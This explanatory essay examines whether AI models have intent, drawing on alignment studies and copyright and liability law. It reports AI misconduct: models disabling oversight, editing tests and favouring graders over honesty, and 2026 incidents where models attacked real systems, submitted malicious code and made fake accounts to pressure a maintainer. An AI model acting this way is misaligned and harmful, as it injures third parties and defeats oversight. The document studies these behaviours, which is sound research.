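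If we insist on a separate belief for every step, many ordinary human actions will fail the test as well. A practised driver presses the brake to slow down without representing the pedal as a means to anything. A reasonable compromise is to ask whether the agent tries another method when the first one fails. A driver who finds that the brake has failed will try the handbrake. Similarly, an agent that finds the test file locked may look for another way to make the tests pass, while one acting only from habit will keep trying the same edit.

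### Intent as successful prediction

Others think no inspection is needed. They hold that a system has beliefs and aims if attributing them to it predicts its behaviour well enough, a view familiar from Dennett's intentional stance.

Smolin and Wilder (2026) provide some of the best evidence for applying this view to beliefs in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They asked 16 questions about each case, some about how likely something was and others about a decision, such as whether to accept a bet. They then tried to summarise a model's answers with a single number between 0 and 1, its degree of belief, and predict the remaining answers from it. They required the chance of choosing an action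 to rise steadily with the number, because otherwise one number could encode almost any behaviour.

For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the answers correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Predictions for the most capable models stayed accurate in an area or for a type of decision that the researchers had not used to fit their method. Weaker models were less consistent. They often acted only at a higher probability when the researchers described the decision as a bet, even though the payoffs were the same.

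This is good evidence that attributing beliefs to these models is useful, at least in one-off decisions about yes-or-no questions. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with every result and still deny that the models believe anything. They also told the models what to aim for, so the study provides less evidence about aims that a model might have of its own.

Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural version of their definition of intent. Roughly, if an agent changes its policy when we guarantee an outcome, it intended that outcome. They prove that this version is equivalent to the one based on the agent's beliefs if the agent always chooses the best policy, however we change its environment, and changes policy only when it gains by it. No real language model fully meets these conditions, though some may come close.

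Without such conditions, the behavioural test attributes intentions to too many systems. A thermostat stops heating a room if something else keeps the room warm, so by this test the thermostat intends the room to be warm. Block's conversation machine would also seem to have aims if its programmers had listed suitable replies. Someone who relies on prediction alone has to either accept these results or add a requirement about how the system works inside.

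A more serious problem for alignment is that an agent that aims to write working code and one that aims to please its supervisor may act identically whenever the supervisor checks the work. A defender of the predictive view can correctly reply that the two would act differently when unchecked, but nobody has yet observed those cases. Evidence from inside the model could help distinguish the two agents before those cases arise.

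### Intent as a conscious state

Searle, whose Chinese Room argument appeared earlier, ties mental states to consciousness. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) builds on his definition of intentionality, the property of being about something. It argues that intentionality is more than "representational structure" because it relates a subject to an object as the subject encounters that object. On this view, if there is no subject, nothing is about anything for the system, so it can't intend an outcome.

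Someone who believes that intent requires consciousness can accept every experiment described so far and still deny that the model intended anything. They could deny it even if researchers had traced every step from the model's representation of an outcome to its action. On this view, no interpretability result could establish intent without an accepted theory of which processes produce consciousness.

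An agent with no experiences could find the password check, turn it off whenever it represents itself as unsupervised, and turn it on again before each inspection. On Searle's view, neither this agent nor one that broke the check by accident has intentions. But the two will later behave very differently. Their developers need a word for that difference, and if they can't use "intent", they will have to invent a substitute with most of the same uses.

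Consciousness is more plausibly relevant to blaming a machine than to predicting its behavior. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* says that moral responsibility requires agency structured by reasons and commitments, and the capacity to attribute actions to oneself. One could require all of this, and consciousness too, before blaming a machine, but use a less demanding notion of intent to predict what it will do.

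### Intent that belongs to a character

A language model can write as a helpful assistant in one conversation and as a swindler in the next. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) concludes that a dialogue system is best understood as playing characters, with no true voice of its own. On this view, the system does not literally have beliefs and intentions, but it can play characters that do. If it gives an out-of-date answer, it may be playing a truthful character with the beliefs of a knowledgeable person in 2018. If it says something false "deliberately", it is playing a deceptive character.

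Shanahan (2024) writes in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* that the role-play framing lets people use ordinary psychological language "with a degree of impunity", since it claims little about the machine. Under this framing, one deceptive conversation does not show that the model itself is deceptive. The framing also suggests a test, which is to ask the same question in a different context, where a character's deception probably won't persist.

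Smolin and Wilder had models reason about a case several times before estimating a probability. About half of the variation in the estimates for a given case depended on which line of reasoning the model happened to write first. Some of a model's beliefs therefore seem to belong to a particular run rather than to the weights. But beliefs inferred from one run usually helped predict answers in another, which suggests that runs of the same model have a good deal in common.

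Attributing an intention to a character the model plays, rather than to the model itself, is less reassuring when the system can act. If an actor playing a thief takes a real wallet from someone in the audience, the owner has lost it, whoever intended the theft. Similarly, a coding agent that turns off a check while playing a careless programmer has really turned it off. And if training makes one character appear in nearly every conversation, it makes little practical difference whether we say the character or the model has an aim. The distinction may still matter when developers try to remove the aim, since a new prompt might replace the character but leave a more general tendency in place.

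### Measuring behaviour without attributing intent

The remaining option is to stop talking about intent. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that there is no strong evidence that AI systems have the intentionality people attribute to them. A developer who agrees can still count how often an agent edits tests or disables checks, estimate the damage, and decide whether to release the agent. Ashton's point about side effects supports this approach, because a company that looked only for malicious aims would miss most of the harm careless agents cause.

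Some researchers keep the idea of intent but try to measure it. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proposes an "intention quotient", calculated from an agent's recorded behaviour. If one episode gives too little evidence, the method generates similar scenarios and adds their results until it can reach a conclusion or hits a limit. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) instead defines intent by design, so an outcome is intentional if the algorithm has the structure it does in order to produce that outcome. This definition works well for a program that someone built to deceive, but less well for the coding agent, whose developers may have wanted it to repair programs and accidentally trained it to edit tests.

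If developers give up the idea of intent, they lose a way of predicting behaviour in new situations. Suppose that two agents each turn off a check in 2 of every 100 supervised trials. One does so because it misreads files at random, and the other does so whenever it represents the supervisor as distracted. If the company removes the supervisor, the first agent will probably continue at about the same rate, while the second may turn off every check it finds. The developers could discover this by running unsupervised trials and counting again, without using the word "intent", but they would have little reason to run those trials unless they had first asked what the agent might be trying to do.

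## Evidence about intent in current models

Alignment researchers have looked for intent mainly in what they call scheming, where a model covertly and strategically pursues goals that conflict with what people want. Until 2025, most of the evidence was transcripts of models misbehaving in invented scenarios. Researchers have since found ways to change what a model believes and compare its choices, and in 2026 they also had real incidents to investigate.

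### Lessons from ape language research

In the 1960s and 1970s, several psychologists thought they were teaching apes to use language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". Her admirers thought she had composed a phrase, although she might have been naming the water and then the bird. Herb Terrace, who worked with a chimpanzee called Nim, documented every exchange and analysed the signs statistically. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. One of Nim's "sentences" used 16 signs to ask for an orange, and he may have learned only that signing a lot brought food sooner.

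Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* that research on scheming has repeated these mistakes. They work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Without claiming that scheming is impossible, they criticize many studies for relying on anecdotes, lacking control conditions, not saying clearly what would count as scheming, and too readily describing models as wanting or knowing things.

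In a 2024 study, Alexander Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, told models to achieve a goal at all costs, then let them discover that their developers wanted something else. Some models took steps such as disabling an oversight mechanism, and the researchers wrote that the transcripts generally made it very clear that "models understand that they are scheming". But to do this, a model needs only enough functional understanding to follow the instruction, recognise the obstacle and remove it. A model that was simply obeying the words "at all costs" would act the same way as one that had adopted the goal as its own.

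Other studies make a similar leap. In one, models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use, and the researchers concluded that models often know when they are being evaluated. Summerfield and colleagues compare this to an image classifier that can tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. Sorting transcripts is again a functional ability. To know that it is in a test, a model would need an internal state that represents its own present situation.

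Control conditions could rule out some explanations of a model's behaviour that don't involve intent. When a model is told both to finish its work and to shut itself down, it sometimes keeps working, and researchers may report that it resisted shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest also giving the model equally contradictory instructions about which of two desserts to recommend. If it wavers just as much, the original result was alarming only because the scenario involved shutdown. They also criticise a study of cheating at chess. They accept that OpenAI's o3 model cheated when it tried to rewrite the board, which it did in 74 per cent of games, but the study's definition of cheating also covered unexpected moves, which might only have been bad ones.

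Defenders of this research can reply that one clear example is enough to reveal a danger. Summerfield and colleagues answer that when a tennis player wrongly calls a serve out, we can't tell whether she is cheating until we know how often she does it and in whose favour. Defenders can also reply that models sometimes state their plans in the reasoning they write before answering. Summerfield and colleagues accept this as suggestive, but in one study models that had used a hint mentioned it in only 20 to 30 per cent of cases, so written reasoning is an incomplete record of what produced an answer. They concede a third reply, that models, unlike apes, are getting cleverer every few months, and agree that researchers may sometimes have to publish before running every control.

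The hardest objection to answer is that scheming could be a form of obedience. Summerfield and colleagues say that it would then be much less worrying, because people can tell an obedient model what to do. That is only partly reassuring, since some users will tell a model to succeed at all costs, and the people it deceives on their behalf will be no better off. But the objection means that a transcript of scheming does not show that the model has an aim of its own. To support that conclusion, a study has to show that the model's choice depends on what it represents its action as achieving.

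### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The trained model may be trying to do what its developers intended or to please the grader, and both aims produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two possibilities by giving models false beliefs. One of their tests concerned single and double quotation marks in computer code, which work equally well:

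1. They took two copies of the same model.
2. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, according to which the grader prefers single marks and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. They trained the other copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks.
4. They measured how often each copy used single marks and subtracted the second rate from the first. A positive result means that the model tends to follow the grader.

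The documents described what each party wanted but never how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers needed two parties with opposite wishes because an earlier version with only one party had failed. In that version, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law favoured a certain coding style and inferred that the leadership must favour it too.

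To check the method, the researchers applied it to three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. It usually identified the right party. The main exception was the model trained to please users, which seemed to lean slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers then tested four versions of o3, saved at different stages of a capabilities training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions followed the grader more, while the balance between the other parties changed much less.

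Quotation marks are morally neutral, so the researchers also tested a conflict between honesty and finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then either keep the promise or break it to complete the task. In each condition, the documents described the leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader preferred. The table shows how often the model broke its promise. Each figure is based on about 300 trials.

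| Version of o3 | Grader believed to reward finishing the task | Grader believed to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The change of belief roughly doubled the odds that the early version would break its promise, but it multiplied the late version's odds by nearly 70. The right-hand column shows why ordinary tests can mislead. If researchers had tested both versions only while the models believed the grader rewarded honesty, the late version would have looked more honest than the early one.

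This experiment is closer to a test of intent than a transcript is, because a transcript records one choice under one set of beliefs. The formal definitions of intent compare an agent's choice with what it would have chosen if the link between its action and the outcome had been different. Højmark and colleagues made that comparison by holding the task fixed and changing which action would win the grader's approval. The late version's choice usually changed with it.

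The experiment also doesn't rely on the model's explanation of its own behaviour. In related tests, the o3 versions reasoned openly about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent, so reading only the reasoning would have missed some cases. The experiment's prompt leaves out the grader's preference, since a model may recognise a stated preference as a test. In one example where the prompt did state it, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and chose the users' style.

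A limited kind of representational understanding would be enough to support the claim that the model acts on beliefs about its grader. Associating graders with honesty would not be enough, because both sets of documents mention the grader, the leadership, honesty and finishing the task. The model has to keep track of who wants what and use that information in a task that doesn't provide it. The result does not require any experience of wanting approval.

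It also does not prove that the model represented the grader's approval when it chose, because training may have given the model a habit of doing whatever it associates with graders. In one transcript, the late version recalled what both parties wanted, decided to side with the grader and called its plan "explicit deception". In another, it recalled only what the grader wanted. A model that has forgotten the leadership's wishes isn't choosing to defy them, so part of the measured preference may reflect what the model remembers. The researchers picked both transcripts as illustrations, so neither shows how common its pattern is.

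Further evidence comes from models that learned to cheat by altering the tests of their code when Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained them. In one of these, a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in favour of the grader on one point of coding style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original. The documents never mentioned this kind of cheating, so the model had probably learned something more general than how to alter tests. The evidence about o3 is narrower, because it comes from one training run and mostly from short tasks. Training on invented documents might also have changed the models in unintended ways. And the method can't distinguish a model that values approval for itself from one that seeks it to protect some other goal.

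### An attack that the model itself called harmful

In July 2026, AISI was testing whether models could break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data, an exercise known as capture the flag. The *Incident Report* from AISI explains that the institute ran such tests under deliberately permissive conditions, with internet access and without some of the usual safety filters. The programmer Simon Willison quotes AISI's technical report, which counts 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts. Some of the actions targeted real people.

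In the most serious case, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). The attempt failed, and AISI found no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

Nobody designed this scenario to tempt a model into misconduct, so it avoids one of Summerfield and colleagues' objections. But Cyber Daily, a trade news site, reports that AISI set up the tasks incorrectly, leaving them with no apparent solution, and that this pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. The rate of nine in 43 is therefore a poor guide to what Mythos 5 would do in a task it could complete honestly.

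Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test as a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people.

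Mythos 5 may have known it would hurt someone and not cared, or it may have judged that it would hurt someone only because it was asked. Similarly, a cook who knows that a guest is allergic to nuts may still serve a dish containing them because he isn't thinking of the allergy, although he would have called the dish dangerous if asked. The model may also have believed, while it was attacking, that the person was part of the exercise. That belief would have been wrong in the original incident but correct in the replays, where the person was simulated.

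These explanations attribute different states of mind to the model: knowing harm, negligence and a mistake about the facts. The model's answers require only functional understanding, in that it must work out from a description that the action would hurt somebody. The claim that it attacked despite knowing this is true only if that judgement was also present as an internal state while the model was choosing, and if that state represented the target as real.

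The fake accounts raise the same problem. Inventing people to influence a maintainer takes a good functional grasp of how people respond to pressure. But the accounts alone don't show whether Mythos 5 represented the maintainer as a real person, which would make them an attempt to deceive him, or as a character in an exercise, which would make them closer to a bluff in a game.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated. This seems right, because Mythos 5's reasoning also described the setting as simulated when its targets were real. Järviniemi and colleagues also found similar results in models from other companies. In separate simulations, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models.

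### Why a model went on calling the internet simulated

Anthropic had meanwhile searched about 481 million transcripts and found four similar incidents in its own testing, in which Claude models had broken into real systems during capture-the-flag exercises. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In July, Anthropic said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed these were part of the simulation. In September, it withdrew that claim, saying it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from Claude's own statements about them.

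The incident that worried Anthropic most again involved Mythos 5, which published malicious software in a public repository and used the result to enter a real company's database. The model repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. Anthropic's researchers later showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence it had seen during the incident, without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79 per cent of the evidence to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in only about 1 per cent of its steps.

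Mythos 5 could therefore recognise the evidence but mostly failed to do so when it had a task to finish. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. Functional understanding is enough to support that description, because the model judged the same evidence differently in different contexts. Showing that the model was lying about what it believed would take much more, and Anthropic found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of being misleading.

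The researchers also paused copies of the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged that they might in up to about 88 per cent of its answers soon after it had committed to the attack, but almost never by the time it published the software.

The researchers tested whether such doubts influenced the model's choices by editing the transcript just before the decision to attack and letting the model continue. Stronger signs that the internet was real raised the proportion of continuations in which the model said it was or might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. But the model took actions outside the exercise about 45 per cent of the time, whichever signs it saw. Only a flat statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet, not a replica, clearly changed what it did. After that, it never continued with the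 original method, although in 22 per cent of cases it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

This pattern looks more like recklessness than an aim to cause harm. Mythos 5 continued when harm was possible and mostly stopped when it was certain, like a driver who speeds through fog because the road is probably empty but brakes when he sees someone. The driver does not want to hit anyone, but he takes a risk he should not take.

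The replays by Järviniemi and colleagues fit this reading less well, because the model frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked, that real people would be harmed. But it may not have made the same judgement while it was choosing what to do. Højmark and colleagues used invented documents to train in beliefs about graders. Training in the belief that the targets are real in the same way might help settle the matter, because researchers would not need to ask a question to elicit it.

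Anthropic uses "recklessness" for a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. A model could have that tendency without being aware of the danger, whereas recklessness under the *Model Penal Code* requires that a person consciously disregard a risk. By the legal standard, the decision to attack looks more reckless than the later publication of the software, because the model acknowledged the danger much more readily when it made that decision. This comparison assumes that the model's answers to questions reflect what it would have represented had it not been asked.

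There are reasons to doubt that assumption. The model's answers acknowledged possible harm in 27 per cent of cases when the researchers described the question as private, compared with 13 per cent otherwise. When the model acknowledged some risk and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it switched in 56 per cent of cases to stating that everything was certainly simulated, and stopped or reduced its activity in only 7 per cent. Answers that change this easily fit poorly with the coherence standard for beliefs.

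Another experiment suggests that what the model had recently been doing mattered as much as what it knew. The model stopped 90 per cent of the time when the last thing in its context was a reminder from the researchers that only certain systems were within the exercise. It stopped only 40 per cent of the time when three steps of its own work came after the reminder, even though the reminder was still in its context.

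### Authorisation and the name of a real company

Claude Opus 4.7 behaved differently. It was looking for a fictional company, found a real one with almost the same name and attacked that instead. It recognised that the company was real and said so in 89 per cent of answers to later questions. But in 75 per cent of answers to another question, it said it had permission. When the researchers asked who had given permission and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model conceded every time that it did not.

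The researchers then changed what the model saw to find out which belief its actions depended on. With the unmodified transcript, the model acted against the company's systems about 69 per cent of the time. Adding a record showing that the business had existed for years barely changed the rate, to 67 per cent. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced it to 23 per cent, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read and altered nothing. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

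Opus 4.7's choice therefore depended on signs that the attack was forbidden, and hardly at all on further signs that the company was real. This supports the claim that it acted on a mistaken belief about permission, a belief that requires only a narrow representational understanding of what the exercise allowed. Anthropic calls this attack reckless too. Under the *Model Penal Code*, it may be closer to negligence, because in replays of the key moments the model considered in its reasoning whether it might lack permission only 1.5 per cent of the time.

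A third model, which Anthropic has not released, stopped attacking when it recognised a real company's name, which looks like acting on knowledge that it was doing harm. That outcome may have been lucky, since the model stopped within ten steps in only 5.5 per cent of cases when the researchers replayed that moment. It never stopped when they replaced the real name with a fictitious one. It always stopped when they began its next piece of reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and never when they began it with a statement that the internet was simulated.

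This model's written conclusions seem to have controlled its actions. It knew the company was real but usually attacked anyway, because it rarely drew that conclusion explicitly from the name. Training a model to draw the conclusion explicitly may be easier than changing how much it cares about harm. However, inserting a sentence into the model's text doesn't identify the internal state that the sentence changed.

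### From reading an internal state to changing it

Anthropic also examined Mythos 5's internal activity for doubts that the model had not expressed. One tool measured how closely this activity resembled the activity that usually precedes a given word. Activity associated with words such as "perhaps" appeared at 11.6 per cent of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2 per cent in similar text. The researchers also used natural language autoencoders, which translate internal activity into English. The model explicitly called the environment simulated in 234 steps, and in 44 of these the translation indicated that the environment was real.

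Anthropic treats these results as weak evidence that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. This caution is justified because the translations can contain false claims and the difference in the other measure was small. Both methods also only decode information. To show that Mythos 5 attacked despite representing the internet as real, researchers would have to strengthen or suppress that representation and see whether the model became less or more likely to attack.

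Højmark and colleagues cite a similar experiment by Anthropic on another model, Claude Fable 5, described in its system card, the safety report released with the model. Probes showed that the model represented training tasks differently according to how easy they were to cheat on. This distinction grew during training, as did the model's unstated reasoning about graders. When the researchers pushed the model's internal activity away from its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward.

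A drop in reward after pushing on a model's internal state is more direct evidence of intent than a transcript or a probe, because it ties that state to what the model did. The claim requires at least representational understanding, meaning that the model has a state that tracks the grader and uses it to score well. The drop could also mean that the push damaged the model's abilities in general. A push of the same size in an unrelated direction would test this.

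A model can use a representation of the grader without aiming to please it, just as a student may think about the examiner only to work out what an ambiguous question means. To show that Fable 5 intended to win approval, researchers would need evidence that it chose actions because it represented them as leading to approval. The contrastive experiment provides such evidence for o3 but does not identify the internal state responsible. Researchers could combine both methods on one model by reversing its belief about what the grader rewards, suppressing its representation of the grader, and checking whether the belief still changed its choice.

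## Why copyright law and alignment research answer differently

A judge in a copyright case decides whether a company was entitled to copy certain works. The copying has already happened, and the judge weighs its purpose and its effect on authors. A safety evaluator tries to predict what a model will do, often in situations that nobody has observed yet.

The two answers can change independently. The U.S. Copyright Office considers that a developer using an audio model to remove distortion from recordings has a better claim to a transformative purpose than one using it to make new music. Training may also count as more transformative if the developer effectively prevents the model from giving users excerpts of books, or from writing creative text at all. Software outside the model can enforce such a restriction without changing the model's weights. The developer's legal position would then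 improve, although the model would understand exactly as much as before.

Two models can also differ in ways that matter to alignment but not to copyright. Suppose a company trains two models on the same books for the same product, but one of them aims to please its grader whenever it can. An evaluator would want to keep that model away from unsupervised work, but a judge would have no reason to treat the copying of the books differently unless one model had memorised more of them.

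### Whose state of mind counts

Many legal rules do depend on what someone knew or intended, but judges usually look for that state of mind in a person. The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) had to decide whose mind to examine in *Quoine v B2C2*, a dispute about trades that computer programs had made with no human involvement. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. B2C2 traded on it with software designed by a Mr Boonen. On 19 April 2017, three things happened:

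1. Quoine had failed to make necessary changes to several of its systems, and the exchange ran short of orders.
2. B2C2's software switched to a fallback price that Boonen had set for an empty market. It offered to sell the currency ether for about 10 bitcoin each, far above the market price.
3. Quoine's software closed the positions of some customers who had traded with borrowed money. It bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's.

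Quoine reversed the trades and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that its customers had bought by mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract can be void if one party was mistaken about its terms and the other party knew of the mistake, but nobody at B2C2 knew about these trades until they were complete.

The court held that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's, because a deterministic program, which always gives the same output for the same input, does only what its programmer has set it to do. The judges asked whether Boonen had known, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the fallback price, and whether he had meant to exploit this. They also considered anything he might have learned between writing the software and the trades. They accepted that he had chosen the price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The morning after the trades, he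 had sent an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". The judges thought a man who had planned to profit from a breakdown would not have reacted like this. According to Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020), a majority of four judges upheld the ruling for B2C2.

Nobody in *Quoine* needed to ask what the software understood. The court's rule would be harder to apply to a language model, because the court described a deterministic program as one that gives the same output for the same input and whose developer has decided what that output should be. A language model generally meets the first condition if random sampling is turned off. It doesn't meet the second, because training set its weights. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses whose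 mental state should count when such a system makes a contract on its own. *Quoine* suggests a partial answer, since the court also counted what the person running an algorithm learns later. A company that found out its agent was exploiting customers' mistakes, and left it running, would probably count as knowing about them whether or not the agent represented them as mistakes.

### Agents without intentions

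In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue for avoiding the search for a mental state altogether. They start from the premise that current AI programs do not have intentions in the way people do, and worry that rules requiring intent would therefore leave nobody liable. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a politician's criminal record and it invents several crimes. To win a defamation case in the US, a public figure must show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If a chatbot can't be in either state, a company could escape liability by replacing a human writer with a machine.

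Ayres and Balkin propose two remedies familiar to lawyers. A court can presume that a program intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or it can ignore intent and ask whether the people who designed and used the program took reasonable care. They would treat a chatbot that falsely accuses people of crimes like a badly designed product, and ask how its developer chose the training data, tested the model and filtered its answers. Courts are more lenient with human speakers partly because people might keep quiet if any honest error could ruin them, but Ayres and Balkin point out that programs don't have this fear.

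Copyright infringement does not require intent, but intent affects the penalty. US courts can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement. Ayres and Balkin think a model cannot infringe wilfully, so they would examine the conduct of the people responsible for it. They would also make fair use depend on whether the company had taken reasonable steps to prevent copying, such as installing filters. Under that rule, a court would consider evidence about the filters without needing to decide whether the model understands text.

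Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, reach a similar result without denying that machines have intentions. They describe legal intent as a tool for allocating responsibility, which courts have often used without looking into anyone's mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man said he had agreed to sell his farm only as a joke. The court held him to the sale because it judged his intent by how his words and conduct reasonably appeared to the buyer. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds, by attributing to them what their employees knew or intended. Gervais and Nay would let courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, while holding people or companies responsible for it. They write that whether the system's internal picture of the world amounts to understanding is "beside the point for law".

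An experiment in the same article shows how lawyers and alignment researchers can need different things from the same evidence. Gervais and Nay told an AI agent to build a server with a login system, then obstructed it with missing software, file permission errors and corrupted settings. In fifty trials the agent often changed its methods but never its goal, even when it gave up. Courts commonly infer purpose from this kind of persistence. An alignment researcher would learn less from it, because Gervais and Nay had supplied the goal and the agent may simply have been obedient. The trials don't show what the agent would do if an instruction conflicted with an aim it had acquired in training. They may be enough evidence to hold a company responsible for what its agent did, but not to trust the agent unsupervised.

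Legal scholars who want the machine itself to follow rules will need more of the alignment researchers' evidence. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey human laws. A regulator who adopted this proposal would have to find out whether an agent obeys the law in general or only when it internally represents itself as supervised.

### What a mistake costs

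Mistakes also have different consequences for lawyers and safety evaluators. Suppose delaying a harmless model does 1 unit of harm, while releasing a model that intends to deceive its users does 99. If *p* is the probability that the model has this intention, the expected harm is 1 − *p* from delay and 99*p* from release, so delay is better whenever *p* is above 1 per cent. In most civil cases, by contrast, a court accepts a disputed fact if it is more likely than not, which treats an error in either direction as about equally bad.

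Someone who puts the probability at 10 per cent could therefore delay the model and also reject the claim of deceptive intent in a lawsuit without contradicting herself, because her belief is the same in both cases and only the decision differs. The serious harm that could follow from missing a danger can justify a precaution on weak evidence, but it is not evidence that the danger exists, so it doesn't justify a researcher in writing that the model intended to deceive.

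| Decision | Wrongly denying understanding | Wrongly attributing it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether training is fair use | A court accepts too easily that a model learned only word statistics, and overlooks what it took from authors | A court treats the model as a human reader, and gives its developer freedoms that only readers should have |
| Who is liable for other harm | Victims receive nothing because the rule required an intent that no one could prove | A company blames its model for a risk that its own staff chose to take |
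| Whether a model is safe to release | Evaluators dismiss deliberate deception as random error | Developers try to change a model's aims when it had only misread a file |

Copyright rulings on AI training also have high stakes. The Copyright Alliance told the U.S. Copyright Office that unlicensed training could cause "immeasurable harm" to creators. The investment firm a16z told the office that liability would "either kill or significantly hamper" the development of AI models. Both are predictions about the effects of allowing or restricting training. A court's mistake about whether a model understands text would contribute to these harms only if it changed the ruling, and under the audience argument, the ruling shouldn't depend on whether the model understands.

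Copyright errors are also easier to correct than alignment errors. An appeal court can reverse a bad ruling, a legislature can change the rule, and damages can make up for lost licence fees, though they won't bring back a novelist who has given up writing. A developer can withdraw a model from its own servers, but it cannot undo an attack the model has carried out or recall weights that other people have downloaded. Evaluators therefore have good reason to investigate possible intent on evidence that would not persuade a court.

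Outside copyright, a mistake in either direction can help a company avoid responsibility. Ayres and Balkin worry about the defence that a machine can't intend anything. If researchers reported that models have aims of their own, a company might instead argue that its model had acted against the company's wishes, like an employee pursuing a private grudge. Holding the company to a standard of reasonable care would work against both defences, because a court would only have to ask what the company should have done to prevent the harm.

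### What the companies told the Copyright Office

This leaves open whether a company may describe its model one way to lawyers and another to scientists. In comments dated 30 October, Anthropic (2023) told the Copyright Office that it used works to analyse "statistical relationships between words and concepts", and that this was "unrelated to any expressive purpose of the work". In the same round of comments, Google described training as a way of "modeling mathematically how language works". OpenAI wrote that a model in pre-training has no interest in "the expressive aspects of individual copyrighted works". Meta said training served to "identify language patterns".

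The Authors Guild (2023), which represents American writers, quoted Google and OpenAI in its reply of 6 December and accused the companies of "shifting their analogies to suit their purposes". It said they had previously compared AI training to a person reading to learn, but now called it only computation. Both comparisons appear in the 2023 comments. Meta also likened a language model to an author who has learned from "reading hundreds or thousands of existing books". According to The Decoder's *Meta, Google, OpenAI defend AI's transformative use of copyrighted data*, OpenAI compared how an image model learns what a cup is to how a child learns it.

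The companies' researchers describe models in ways that sound much closer to comparing them with a reader. In its comments, Anthropic cited its study *Towards Monosemanticity*, published on 5 October 2023, to rebut the idea that a model stitches together memorised documents, and wrote that a model's behaviour "may be driven by general 'concepts' rather than memorization". In 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of tools to help researchers find interpretable features inside its Gemma 2 models. In December of that year, Meta researchers described an experimental "large concept model" that predicts a representation of the next sentence's meaning instead of the next token. In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published the experiments in which Claude 3.5 Haiku planned its rhymes.

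### Whether the two descriptions conflict

The companies have a good defence, which is that the purpose of copying is different from its result. Anthropic explained that it called training non-expressive because it was not reusing protected expression "to communicate it to users". That explanation concerns why the company copied the books and who would receive their text, while the rhyming experiments concern what the finished model can do. Similarly, an index of a novel might record where every word occurs, but nobody would conclude from that detail that its maker meant to supply people with the novel.

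In 2023, Anthropic told the Copyright Office that models derive concepts from text, and it listed concepts with facts and patterns as things copyright doesn't protect. Evidence that a model represents concepts therefore supports this part of its legal argument. Anthropic could not have disclosed in that filing what its researchers discovered in 2025.

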